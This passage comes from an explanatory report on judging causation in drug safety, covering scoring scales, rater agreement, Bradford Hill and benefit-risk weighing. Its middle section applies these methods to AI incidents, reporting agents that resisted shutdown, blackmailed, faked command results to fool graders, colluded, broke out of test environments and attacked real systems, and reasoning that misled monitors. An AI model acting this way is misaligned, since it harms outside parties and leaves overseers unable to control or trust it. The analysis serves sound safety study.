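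The scale therefore makes it hard for a newly discovered reaction to count as definite. Such a reaction gets no points from question 1. If the patient also never restarts the drug, never takes a placebo and never has a toxic level of the drug in the blood, the total can be at most 8, which is too low for "definite".

Reports to regulators usually contain much less information than this patient's records. Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026), in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, had experts score 1,562 drug-event pairs from 215 reports to the FDA. None was definite, 10 were probable, 685 were possible and 867 were doubtful. Only 16 pairs received the point for improvement after stopping the drug, and none received points for rechallenge. One unusually long report supplied 371 of the pairs, so the exact proportions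 mean little. Still, a low score on such reports often reflects missing information rather than evidence that the drug did not cause the harm.

### How often assessors agree

In their original study, Naranjo and colleagues asked two physicians and four pharmacists to judge 63 published cases, first using only the usual definitions of terms such as "definite" and "probable". Any two of them agreed on roughly half the cases. Six weeks later they judged the same cases using the ten questions, and agreement rose to between 83% and 92%.

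Some agreement happens by chance, so researchers usually report a statistic called kappa:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the observed share of cases on which assessors agree, and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when assessors agree on every case. If two assessors agree on 70% of cases and would be expected to agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.4.

Later studies have often found less agreement. LiverTox summarizes a 2008 study by García-Cortés and colleagues in which two reviewers scored 225 suspected liver injuries with both the Naranjo scale and RUCAM, a scale made for the liver. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) compared the WHO-UMC categories with the Liverpool tool, a flowchart based on Naranjo's questions. *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary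 suspect drug identification* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement among the three experts whose judgments served as the standard for testing AI models.

| Study | Method | Assessors and material | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naranjo and colleagues | Usual definitions | 6 assessors, 63 published cases | 0.21 to 0.37, depending on the pair |
| Naranjo and colleagues | Naranjo scale | The same | 0.69 to 0.86, depending on the pair |
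| García-Cortés and colleagues, in LiverTox | Naranjo scale | 2 reviewers, 225 liver cases | 0.17 |
| García-Cortés and colleagues, in LiverTox | RUCAM | The same | 0.71 |
| Mouton and colleagues | WHO-UMC | 4 assessors, 48 hospital cases | 0.61 |
| Mouton and colleagues | Liverpool tool | The same | 0.27 |
| Jung and colleagues | WHO-UMC | 3 experts, 325 judgments about drugs in 50 reports | 0.75 |

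Kappa also depends on the mix of cases, so small differences between studies mean little. But the range from 0.17 to 0.86 for the Naranjo scale is too wide to dismiss. The high figures come from the scale's developers and from published cases, which tend to be well documented. The scale also works poorly for liver injuries. It gives no weight to exactly how soon the injury appeared or how quickly it healed, and it includes a question about toxic blood levels, which rarely help with such cases.

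Assessors can disagree even when they answer the same fixed questions. In the 1981 study, they disagreed most on the question about other possible causes. When Lopez and colleagues compared an AI-assisted person's scores with experts' scores, the same question had the lowest agreement (kappa 0.27). This suggests that the question is still the hardest, although the comparison doesn't measure disagreement between experts. Mouton and colleagues also noticed that one assessor favored "probable", another "possible" and a third "unlikely", whichever method the assessors used.

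Discussion and practice seem to help assessors agree. Jung and colleagues wanted a kappa of at least 0.50 before starting, and their experts missed it on the first five practice cases. After discussing their disagreements, the experts reached the target on five new cases. This makes the judgment more reproducible within one team, but another team might settle on different conventions. Naranjo and colleagues acknowledged that observers could also agree and all be wrong, because no independent standard shows which events a drug really caused.

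FDA staff acknowledge that the process remains informal. *Trust but Verify: Lessons Learned for the Application of AI* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024) describes the agency's attempts to automate parts of it. Reviewers welcomed software that finds duplicate reports, because they could explain how they spot duplicates themselves. Attempts to automate causality judgments went badly, partly because the way clinicians reach them from case reports "is not well defined beyond general principles". In one FDA exercise, three reviewers only had to separate reports where a causal link was at least "possible" from those where it was unlikely or unassessable. All three agreed on 61% of reports, compared with the 25% expected if each had tossed a coin.

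A regulator should therefore treat a rating of "probable" as one assessor's opinion, and get several independent opinions when a decision about a drug depends on a handful of cases.

### Whether the drug causes the harm in general

Twenty cases rated "possible" do not prove that a drug caused the harm, because the same mistake could affect all of them. Bradford Hill's nine considerations help assessors judge whether an association between a drug and a harm is causal.

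| Consideration | What it means for the painkiller |
|---|---|
| Strength | How many times more common is liver failure among users than among similar people? |
| Consistency | Do different researchers, methods and countries give the same result? |
| Specificity | Is the drug linked to liver failure in particular, or to every kind of illness? |
| Temporality | Did patients start the drug before their livers began to fail? |
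| Biological gradient | Is liver failure more common at higher doses? |
| Plausibility | Is there a known way for the drug to injure liver cells? |
| Coherence | Does a causal link fit what researchers already know about the drug and the disease? |
| Experiment | Do cases become rarer when doctors stop prescribing it? |
| Analogy | Do similar drugs damage the liver? |

Hill did not intend these as a checklist with a pass mark. Only temporality is necessary, since a cause has to come before its effect. Specificity is weak evidence, because one product can cause many diseases, as tobacco does. Plausibility depends on what scientists know at the time.

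The strength of an association matters because it limits what else could explain it. If liver failure is 11 times as common among the painkiller's users as among non-users, heavy drinking could fully explain the difference only if it were at least 11 times as common among users and multiplied the risk of liver failure at least 11-fold. A modest difference in drinking could easily produce a ratio of 1.3.

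To measure that ratio, researchers often use a cohort study, which follows people who take the drug and similar people who do not. Suppose they follow 200,000 people on the painkiller and 200,000 on an older one for a year, and find 22 liver failures in the first group and 2 in the second. The risk ratio is 11, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.6 to 47. The first group has 20 extra cases, or 1 per 10,000 users. If the groups are otherwise alike, this confirms the signal, and the probability that the painkiller caused a given user's liver failure is 10/11, or about 91%, before anyone looks at the details of the case.

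A cohort study can also refute a signal, but it can't rule out risks below a certain size. If both groups had 2 cases, the upper end of the 95% interval for the rate among the painkiller's users would be about 1 in 28,000, so the study would rule out a risk of 1 in 10,000 but not one of 1 in 50,000.

FDA slides rank randomized trials as the best evidence for establishing causation, followed by cohort studies, case-control studies (which compare the past drug use of people who have the disease with that of people who don't), and case series. For detecting rare harms, the order is reversed. Randomization makes the groups alike apart from chance, so drinking habits are unlikely to explain a large difference in outcomes between them. But few trials are large enough to detect a harm as rare as the painkiller's.

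For more common harms, researchers can combine trials that are too small individually. A simple pooled analysis averages the logarithms of the risk ratios and gives more weight to more precise trials:

ln(RR pooled) = Σ *wᵢ* ln(RR*ᵢ*) / Σ *wᵢ*, where *wᵢ* = 1 / (standard error*ᵢ*)²

Suppose four trials of a drug each find a risk ratio of 1.5 for heart attacks, with a standard error of 0.35 on the log scale. Each trial's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.76 to 2.98, which includes 1, the value for no effect. Pooling the trials narrows the interval to between 1.06 and 2.11, which excludes 1. But pooling reduces only random error, so if all four trials missed heart attacks that happened after patients dropped out, the combined result would have the same flaw.

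### Single cases that settle the question

Doctors usually rank a report about one patient among the weakest kinds of evidence. In *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, Aronson and Hauben (2006) argue that some of these reports can prove that a drug caused a harm, without a study to confirm it. They describe four types of case and compare each to a way of catching a criminal.

In one type, the injury contains the drug. Some medicines, such as the HIV drug indinavir, can form kidney stones. If a laboratory finds that a stone consists almost entirely of the drug, or of a substance the body made from it, the stone could not have formed without the drug. Aronson and Hauben add that a drug found in an injury may not have caused it. A stone with only a trace of the drug does not qualify, because the drug may have settled on a stone that was already there.

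In another kind of case, the place or pattern of the injury identifies the cause. Some cancer drugs destroy tissue if they leak out of a vein during an infusion, and the damage appears around the leak. An aspirin tablet held against the gum can leave an ulcer in that spot. Sometimes such a case shows that the product caused the harm but not which part of it did. For example, a skin reaction around an injection could come from latex in the container's stopper rather than from the drug.

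A third type depends on a test that recreates the injury. For example, some drugs make the skin react to sunlight. To test for this, a doctor can put a cream containing the drug on one patch of skin and the same cream without the drug on another, then expose part of each patch to ultraviolet light. If only the skin exposed to both the drug and the light reacts, the comparison rules out the cream, the light alone and the drug alone. A negative result is less reliable, because the test sometimes misses real reactions.

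The last type is an infection from the product. Some vaccines and treatments contain live microbes, and other products may be contaminated. If a patient develops an infection and laboratory tests match the organism to the one in the product, the infection can be traced to the product. Aronson and Hauben's examples include blood poisoning from BCG, a live bacterium.

These cases all have evidence that would be nearly impossible to find if the drug had not caused the harm. Suppose an assessor initially puts the chance that a drug caused a patient's illness at 1 in 100. Evidence that is 10 times as likely if the drug caused the illness as if it did not raises that chance to only about 9%, while evidence that is 100,000 times as likely raises it to 99.9%. Jaundice a month after starting a painkiller is closer to the weaker kind of evidence, because viruses and alcohol also cause jaundice.

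The Naranjo scale gives such evidence too little weight. If the first patient ever to develop a stone made of a particular drug has the stone surgically removed and never takes the drug again, the case gets 2 points for timing, 2 for the lack of another cause and 1 for objective evidence. The total of 5 is lower than the liver patient's 8, although the proof is better. Aronson and Hauben still regard the traditional methods as independent and complementary. Rechallenge can also be strong evidence, especially if the patient does not know whether they are getting the drug or a placebo.

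A single case rarely proves that a drug caused the harm. A heart attack caused by a drug usually looks like any other heart attack, and a failed liver seldom contains chemical evidence of what damaged it. Single cases may therefore be the weakest evidence for the kinds of harm most likely to end a drug's sale.

Aronson and Hauben reply, in part, that their list is probably incomplete. Regulators do accept that a drug caused some other harms after very few cases. Ball and colleagues give the example of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that usually begins within minutes or hours of exposure. Assessors attribute it to a drug if the timing fits and there is no other obvious cause. Ball and colleagues also describe how regulators linked natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, to a rare brain infection called PML after only a few cases. The drug could plausibly weaken the immune system,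 and the patients had the virus that causes PML.

Such an argument depends heavily on the disease being rare. If a disease strikes 1 in a million people a year and 10,000 people take a drug for a year, the expected number of cases among them is 0.01. The chance of seeing three or more is about 1 in 6 million. That chance is higher if the illness that the drug treats also makes the disease more common.

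Decisive cases are also useful even if there are few of them. Researchers need known drug reactions to test their screening methods, and these cases supply some whose cause is not in dispute. Hauben and Aronson (2007) developed this idea in *Gold standards in pharmacovigilance*. But a screening method that finds drug-filled kidney stones may still miss a small rise in heart attacks.

Formal studies also often never happen. Aronson and Hauben note that researchers verify only a minority of the reactions that first appear in case reports. Regulators have had to act on such reports anyway, using them as evidence for withdrawing 71% of the 462 products in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*. It therefore helps to know which case reports deserve the most trust.

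Even a decisive case doesn't show how large the risk is, and Aronson and Hauben agree that measuring it takes further studies. One stone made of pure drug proves that the drug can form stones, but the drug could do this in 1 user in 100 or 1 in a million.

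## Deciding whether a model's behavior was deception

When a patient's liver fails, assessors have to work out whether a drug caused it. If a deployed model misleads a user, the developer's logs usually show which model was responsible and what it did beforehand. They rarely show why the model misled the user, and the reason affects how often and in what situations it will do so again.

When the chatbot falsely claimed to have checked a train timetable, its timetable tool may have failed without returning an error, in which case the fault probably affects only that tool. But if training rewarded the chatbot for sounding thorough, it may also falsely claim to have checked medical references and bank balances.

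### Six explanations for the same behavior

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Where the behavior would recur |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | The model had wrong information and gives the same answer when nothing depends on it | Wherever it relies on that information |
| Forgotten or conflicting instructions | The behavior stops when someone repeats the instruction or explains which one comes first | Long tasks, and prompts with the same conflict |
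| Belief that the situation is staged | The behavior stops when the model learns that the people or systems are real | Tests, and real situations that look like tests |
| Behavior rewarded in training | It becomes more common as training goes on, and the training records contain rewarded examples | Tasks that resemble the training, even on new subjects |
| Role-play | It stops when testers remove the dramatic details but leave the choice the same | Fiction and story-like prompts |
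| Scheming | The model pursues the same hidden aim in unrelated tasks, and misbehaves more when it seems unobserved | Wherever deception serves the aim and looks safe, so ordinary tests would miss much of it |

All six can produce deception, but only scheming requires a hidden aim. More than one explanation can be true at once. For example, training might reward a model for deciding that inconvenient obstacles are part of a game, and the model might then sincerely treat a real company as fictional.

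### Replaying the episode

A doctor can stop a drug and restart it, but the patient may have changed in the meantime. A developer can put a model back in nearly the same position as before it misbehaved, using the log. The test has three steps:

1. Cut the log just before the behavior and let the model continue from there, say 100 times. Models choose their words partly at random, so the continuations will differ. The share that contain the behavior is the baseline.
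2. Change one thing that might have caused the behavior, and run another 100 continuations.
3. Change it back, and check that the behavior returns.

Suppose the chatbot falsely claims to have checked the timetable in 40 of 100 replays. The developer adds the sentence "If the timetable will not load, tell the user," and the number falls to 10, a difference of 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 19 to 41). If the developer removes the sentence and the number returns to around 40, the missing instruction was very probably part of the cause.

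A Google DeepMind team used this approach in 2025 to re-examine a well-known claim from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior. Palisade had reported that some models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down. While working through a series of math problems, the models received a message warning that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. Some people took the sabotage as a sign that the models wanted to survive.

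The DeepMind team built a similar test for its own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version of the test | Runs in which the model accepted shutdown at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Instruction that accepting shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same instruction, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
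| No advance instruction, but the shutdown request comes after the model has finished its work | 100% |

The 7% figure covers only runs in which the model complied immediately. The team counted anything else as a failure, including an attempt to hand in answers early, so the other 93% of runs were not necessarily all sabotage.

The results fit a conflict between two instructions much better than they fit self-preservation. The model could not both finish its math problems and let the machine shut down. If self-preservation were the cause, the model should have resisted more when told that a newer model would replace it, and it should have kept resisting after finishing the math, but it did neither. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied with the clearer instructions in all 500 runs each.

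These changes do not fully separate the effect of conflicting instructions from the effect of a belief that the situation was staged. When the model was told to comply but did not do so at once, its reasoning included doubt about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 89% of cases. Stating clearly which instruction took priority would have settled that doubt as well as the conflict.

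Palisade found that clearer wording reduced the resistance but did not always end it. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording in its own test and also found it less effective. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Palisade's later paper, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models and also attributes the resistance to unfinished tasks. Surprisingly, the models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message.

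Some safety researchers are not very reassured by the explanation that a model resisted shutdown to finish its task. Shutdown interferes with almost any task, so such a model could resist in many settings, and nobody can write an instruction for each one. The counterargument is that a model that reliably obeys a general rule is much easier to control than one with its own aim. The experiment's instructions were written for one situation, so it cannot settle whether the model would reliably obey a general rule.

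### The dispute over evidence for scheming

In the 1970s, several teams reported that apes had learned to make sentences in sign language. Herbert Terrace's team then reviewed video of its own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs copied what a teacher had just signed. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on AI scheming is repeating the mistakes of that period. They say it relies on striking anecdotes, uses weak controls, lacks a clear theory and too readily describes models in terms of human motives.

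A good control keeps the situation the same but removes the reason to deceive. If the shopping assistant that favors one retailer invents price comparisons just as often when that retailer is not an option, its bias toward the retailer cannot explain the behavior.

An anecdote can still show that a model is capable of a behavior, as a single decisive case can for a drug, but it doesn't answer the critics' questions about what caused the behavior or how often it occurs.

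Some of the research does use controls. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, models working for a fictional company learned that they were about to be replaced and found material they could use for blackmail. Most still used it when the researchers gave them no goal and told them that the replacement had the same aims, so a conflict of goals was not necessary for the behavior. Anthropic could not tell how much of the behavior came from a desire to survive, bad reasoning about the company's interests or suspicion of the setup.

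In a larger experiment published in September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to consult written rules against deception before acting. They then tested the models in more than 180 situations unlike those in the training and counted "covert actions," such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

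The researchers also varied whether the models' reasoning treated the situation as a test. Covert actions became rarer when it did and more common when it did not, so part of the improvement may have come from models recognizing tests. Covert actions are only a proxy for scheming, since a model can hide that it broke a rule without a lasting goal.

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at the same two organizations studied whether training makes models try to please whoever grades them. They took versions of o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed whose wishes it followed. Later versions followed the grader's wishes more. This resembles a dose-response relationship for a drug, with more training in place of a higher dose.

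Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that deliberately introduced a suspected cause of misbehavior. Researchers trained a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce this kind of behavior, but not that it caused any particular incident.

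### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 grew out of a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each a separate copy of a model with its own task. Each agent had to break into a piece of software using one specified weakness. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

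The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

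Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. They wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their logs and reject answers obtained this way, so they tried to find out how the grader worked and how to falsify their own records. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 logs contained faked command results. The fakes the investigators noticed were small, obvious tests.

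Misunderstood instructions explain little of this. Agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task, and one decided to continue anyway because "task impossible, peers doing it." A search of all the logs found only a handful of agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

The accounts differ on what the agents wanted. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, as did early coverage by The Decoder. METR and Redwood disagreed in a statement to Fortune, reported in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. They said the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how to trick the grader.

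Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60% were mainly seeking information about the grader, and about 30% were mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. An AI model classified the motives, and the investigators did not have time to check its work carefully, so the exact split is uncertain. Better protection of the answers would help prevent theft, but an agent that wants to fool its grader has a reason to interfere with any record that people use to check its work.

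OpenAI also reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found faked results in the logs OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the agents made commands return false results and the logs recorded those results accurately. Anyone reading such a log would still get a false impression of what the agent had done.

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. Its data strongly support the idea that impossible tasks contributed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI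 found that attacks on outside infrastructure could be more than 100 times rarer when models ran with the instructions and software of its public products.

But OpenAI's review of training found that, during a run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch, and some earned rewards for it. Agents in training had also been leaving each other messages since May. An attack of this size may need a rare combination of circumstances, but the behaviors behind it could appear in many other tasks.

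Neither account found much evidence that the agents tried to deceive people at OpenAI. But the agents did mislead Hugging Face, for example by labeling a malicious code change as a temporary diagnostic, so the evidence for deliberate deception is strong. Whether to call it scheming depends partly on whether hiding something from an automated grader counts as hiding it from the developer. Little evidence suggests that the agents had any lasting aim beyond doing well on the test and helping other agents do well.

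OpenAI chose the dates the outside investigation covered and could remove confidential details. How the behavior arose in training was outside the investigation's scope. The logs were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of them. It often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. They also could not run replays on the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it to researchers. A developer that withdraws a model should keep a secure copy that investigators can run.

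### Anthropic's changing explanation

Anthropic's three incidents also happened during hacking tests without the usual cyber safeguards, although the models had their normal safety training. Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the exercise. At the end of August, Anthropic also pointed to motivated reasoning and recklessness, which are alignment problems. In September, it published a much longer assessment and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models wrote. It had also found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but has not yet studied that incident in the same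 depth.

The September assessment relied heavily on replays.

| Model | What it did | What it wrote about its target | What the replays showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | The company was real but part of the exercise | It attacked much less often after clues that nobody had authorized this |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used a password or similar credential from one of them | The internet was simulated | Stronger hints that the internet was real changed what it wrote but not what it did |
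| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated systems after its assigned target shut down | The internet was a replica; later, that one company was real | It usually kept going from the point where it had originally stopped |

Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. Researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described only about 1% of them that way. It could apparently recognize the evidence but interpreted it differently during the task.

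The researchers then replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious software. When they added evidence that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, the same as without that evidence. If the model had acted only because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, the added doubt should have made it more cautious.

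An unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the model's original plan in every replay, although in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic calls the model's behavior reckless because it stopped when harm was certain but not when harm was a serious possibility.

Forgotten instructions may also have contributed. The original task did not say which systems were off limits. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when researchers added a reminder immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

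The internal research model shows that a single episode can mislead. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model had recognized a real company and stopped. In September, researchers replayed up to ten actions from that point, and the model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. It never stopped when they replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and it always stopped when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real. Recognizing the company therefore made the model more likely to stop, but it was probably luck that the model acted on that recognition in the original episode.

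Researchers also told this model that it could end a broken task without penalty if it explained why. It then abandoned the task in every replay within four turns of finding that its target had shut down. The lack of this option was therefore probably one cause of the attack, as impossible tasks were in OpenAI's case.

Anthropic could not find a single root cause in training. It found examples of biased reasoning in training records, but they did not become more common as training went on. It also found no attempt to hide evidence of the attacks and no goal beyond the assigned exercise, which counts against scheming. METR has agreed with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents independently, with access to staff and to logs from a wider period.

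In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so the test doesn't show how they would treat a real company.

### What logs and written reasoning can prove

A reliable log is enough to prove that the chatbot never opened the timetable. But the Hugging Face agents faked the results of some of their commands, so a log is decisive only if the model could not influence what went into it. Records kept by a separate system, such as the timetable site's own list of visitors, are a useful check on the log.

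Written reasoning is harder to use because models do not always write down everything that affects their behavior. It also tends to be stronger evidence when it counts against the model. Suppose investigators think there is a 50% chance that a model knew its target was real. If it would write "this is a simulation" in 70% of cases when it knew and 95% when it did not, reading that sentence would lower the chance only to about 42%. Suppose instead that the model writes "this is a real company and outside my task, but I will continue." If it would write this in 20% of cases when it knew and 0.5% when it did not, the chance would rise to about 98%.

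Asking the model afterward has similar problems. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions, but in 27% when researchers described the answer as a private note that its operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. Anthropic points out that at least some of these answers cannot have been honest reports of what the model believed.

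Researchers can also look for signs of a belief in a model's internal activity. Anthropic's tools found signs that Mythos 5 believed the environment was real at 44 of the 234 actions for which it had explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning. Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence because the tools sometimes produce made-up explanations. It trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than replays or internal readings, mainly because researchers have more experience with the first two. But replays do not depend on the model's honesty, and they did the most to overturn the July explanation.

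Misleading reasoning can also evade the systems meant to catch it. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read models' reasoning, on the three incidents. They caught two but missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated, with nobody at risk. A separate monitor that could block actions in real time reliably caught this kind of behavior.

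Anthropic revised its explanation of the three incidents twice in about two months, but it was clear from the start what the models had done to real systems. A developer can suspend a model for what it did and investigate the cause while it is suspended.

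## Weighing a drug's benefits against its risks

Regulators sometimes leave a drug on sale after establishing that it kills some of the people who take it. Chemotherapy, for example, can cause fatal infections, but doctors use it because untreated cancer would kill many more patients. US law requires drugs to be safe, but every drug can do harm, so the FDA counts a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks for the uses on its label. Proof that a drug causes serious harm is therefore not enough on its own to show that the drug is unsafe.

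### How the two agencies set out the comparison

The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) describes a four-part framework. For each part, reviewers record the evidence and its uncertainties, then their conclusions and reasons.

| Part | What reviewers consider | A typical uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| The condition | How severe the illness is and how it affects patients' lives | How the illness develops in different patients |
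| Existing treatments | How well they work, how safe they are and who cannot take them | How well they meet patients' needs |
| Benefit | How large the effect is and whether it matters to patients | Whether the effect lasts in long-term use |
| Risk and its management | How severe, common and reversible the harm is, and whether anything can prevent it | How often a rare harm occurs, and whether safety measures will work in practice |

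Reviewers finish with an overall conclusion, and they can repeat the exercise when new evidence appears after approval.

Because of the first two parts, the FDA may accept a risk from one drug that it would not accept from another. It tolerates less risk when patients have safer treatments, or when healthy people would take the drug to prevent an illness. It also judges a drug by its effects on the intended patients as a group, so it may reject a drug that some of them would knowingly accept. The FDA is more likely to approve a drug if doctors can tell in advance which patients will benefit most or face the least risk.

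The EMA summarizes the main results in an effects table. Its *Benefit-risk methodology project* (2014) gives an example for vandetanib, a thyroid cancer drug. This is a shortened version.

| Effect | Placebo | Vandetanib | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time until the cancer grows or the patient dies | 19.3 months | 30.5 months | No clear effect yet on how long patients live |
| Tumor shrinks by at least 30% | 13% | 45% | Possibly less effective in patients without a certain mutation |
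| Severe diarrhea | 2.0% | 10.8% | Patients will take the drug for longer than the trial followed them |
| Severe disturbance of the heart's electrical activity | 1.0% | 13.4% | More dangerous heart problems might follow |
| Severe infection | 36.4% | 49.8% | Short follow-up, as for diarrhea |

The table also shows that regulators dealt with the risks by limiting vandetanib to patients whose cancer was aggressive and causing symptoms, and by planning for research on a lower dose.

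### Numbers needed to treat and to harm

Percentages like these are easier to compare as numbers of patients. The number needed to treat (NNT) is how many people must take a drug for one more person to benefit. The number needed to harm (NNH) is how many must take it for one more person to suffer a particular harm.

NNT = 1 / (share who benefit with the drug − share who benefit without it)

NNH = 1 / (share harmed with the drug − share harmed without it)

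For vandetanib, the number needed to treat (NNT) for a shrunken tumor is 1 / (0.45 − 0.13), or about 3. The number needed to harm (NNH) for a severe heart disturbance is 1 / (0.134 − 0.010), or about 8.

Both numbers depend on what the drug is compared with. Suppose the painkiller from the earlier examples is the only drug for one kind of nerve pain. With it, 60% of patients get good relief, compared with 35% on a placebo, so the NNT is 4. It causes liver failure in 1 of every 10,000 patients, so the NNH is 10,000. For each liver failure, 2,500 more people get relief. The regulator considers one liver failure as bad as leaving 1,000 people in pain, so it keeps the drug on sale.

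A second drug then comes out. It relieves 58% of patients and does not harm the liver.

| Painkiller compared with | NNT | NNH | Extra people relieved per liver failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 4 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| The second drug | 50 | 10,000 | 200 |

The painkiller now relieves 200 extra people for each liver failure, below the 1,000 that the regulator requires. Its risks now outweigh its benefits, although it is as safe and effective as before. The first comparison still applies to patients who cannot take the second drug, so there is a reason to restrict the painkiller instead of withdrawing it.

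No trial can supply the regulator's figure of 1,000. A regulator that set it at 100 would keep the painkiller on sale for everyone.

### Scoring benefits and risks

Multi-criteria decision analysis puts such value judgments into a formula. Analysts score each drug on each benefit and risk, usually from 0 to 100, and give each criterion a weight. The total is

total score = Σ (weight × score)

Suppose drug A scores 80 for effectiveness and 40 for safety, and drug B scores 60 and 90. If effectiveness gets 70% of the weight and safety gets the rest, B has the higher total, 69 to 68. If effectiveness gets 80%, A has the higher total, 72 to 66.

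The method shows which judgment decides the result, but someone still has to choose the weights. *Benefit-risk balance for medicinal products* (CIOMS, 2025) points out that even patients with the same disease disagree about them. CIOMS, an international council that brings together regulators, companies and academics, treats this kind of analysis as an optional extra for cases where the balance is close or very uncertain.

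Scoring can also count the same benefit twice. The full vandetanib table reports the delay in the cancer's growth as both a median and a hazard ratio, and a careless analyst might give points for each. The EMA lists double counting among the common faults in effects tables. The FDA accepts quantitative analyses from companies but says they inform its decision and don't determine it. This is probably sensible for most drugs, because the balance is clear without a score and a precise total cannot make up for poor data.

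### Natalizumab: a proven harm and a return to the market

Natalizumab treats multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the brain and spinal cord. The drug prevents relapses by keeping immune cells out of the brain, but this probably also makes it harder for the body to fight the JC virus, which 50% to 90% of adults carry without symptoms. In some patients, the virus causes the brain infection PML. According to *Is the risk of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy the real reason for natalizumab*, PML kills about 20% of these patients and seriously disables 40% of the survivors.

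The FDA approved natalizumab in 2004 on interim results from two large trials. Doctors soon found three cases of PML, two in people with multiple sclerosis and one in a person with Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. In February 2005 the manufacturers voluntarily suspended sales and trials.

*Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* reports that doctors then examined more than 3,000 people who had taken natalizumab in trials and found no new cases. The three earlier cases among about 3,000 people give a rate of 1 per 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 2.9 per 1,000.

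In March 2006 the FDA's advisers voted to bring the drug back with a prominent warning, for patients taking no other multiple sclerosis drug (*JC Polyomavirus (JCV) and Monoclonal Antibodies*). Sales resumed in July, but only for patients with highly active relapsing disease. American doctors and patients had to enroll in TOUCH, a program that informs them about PML.

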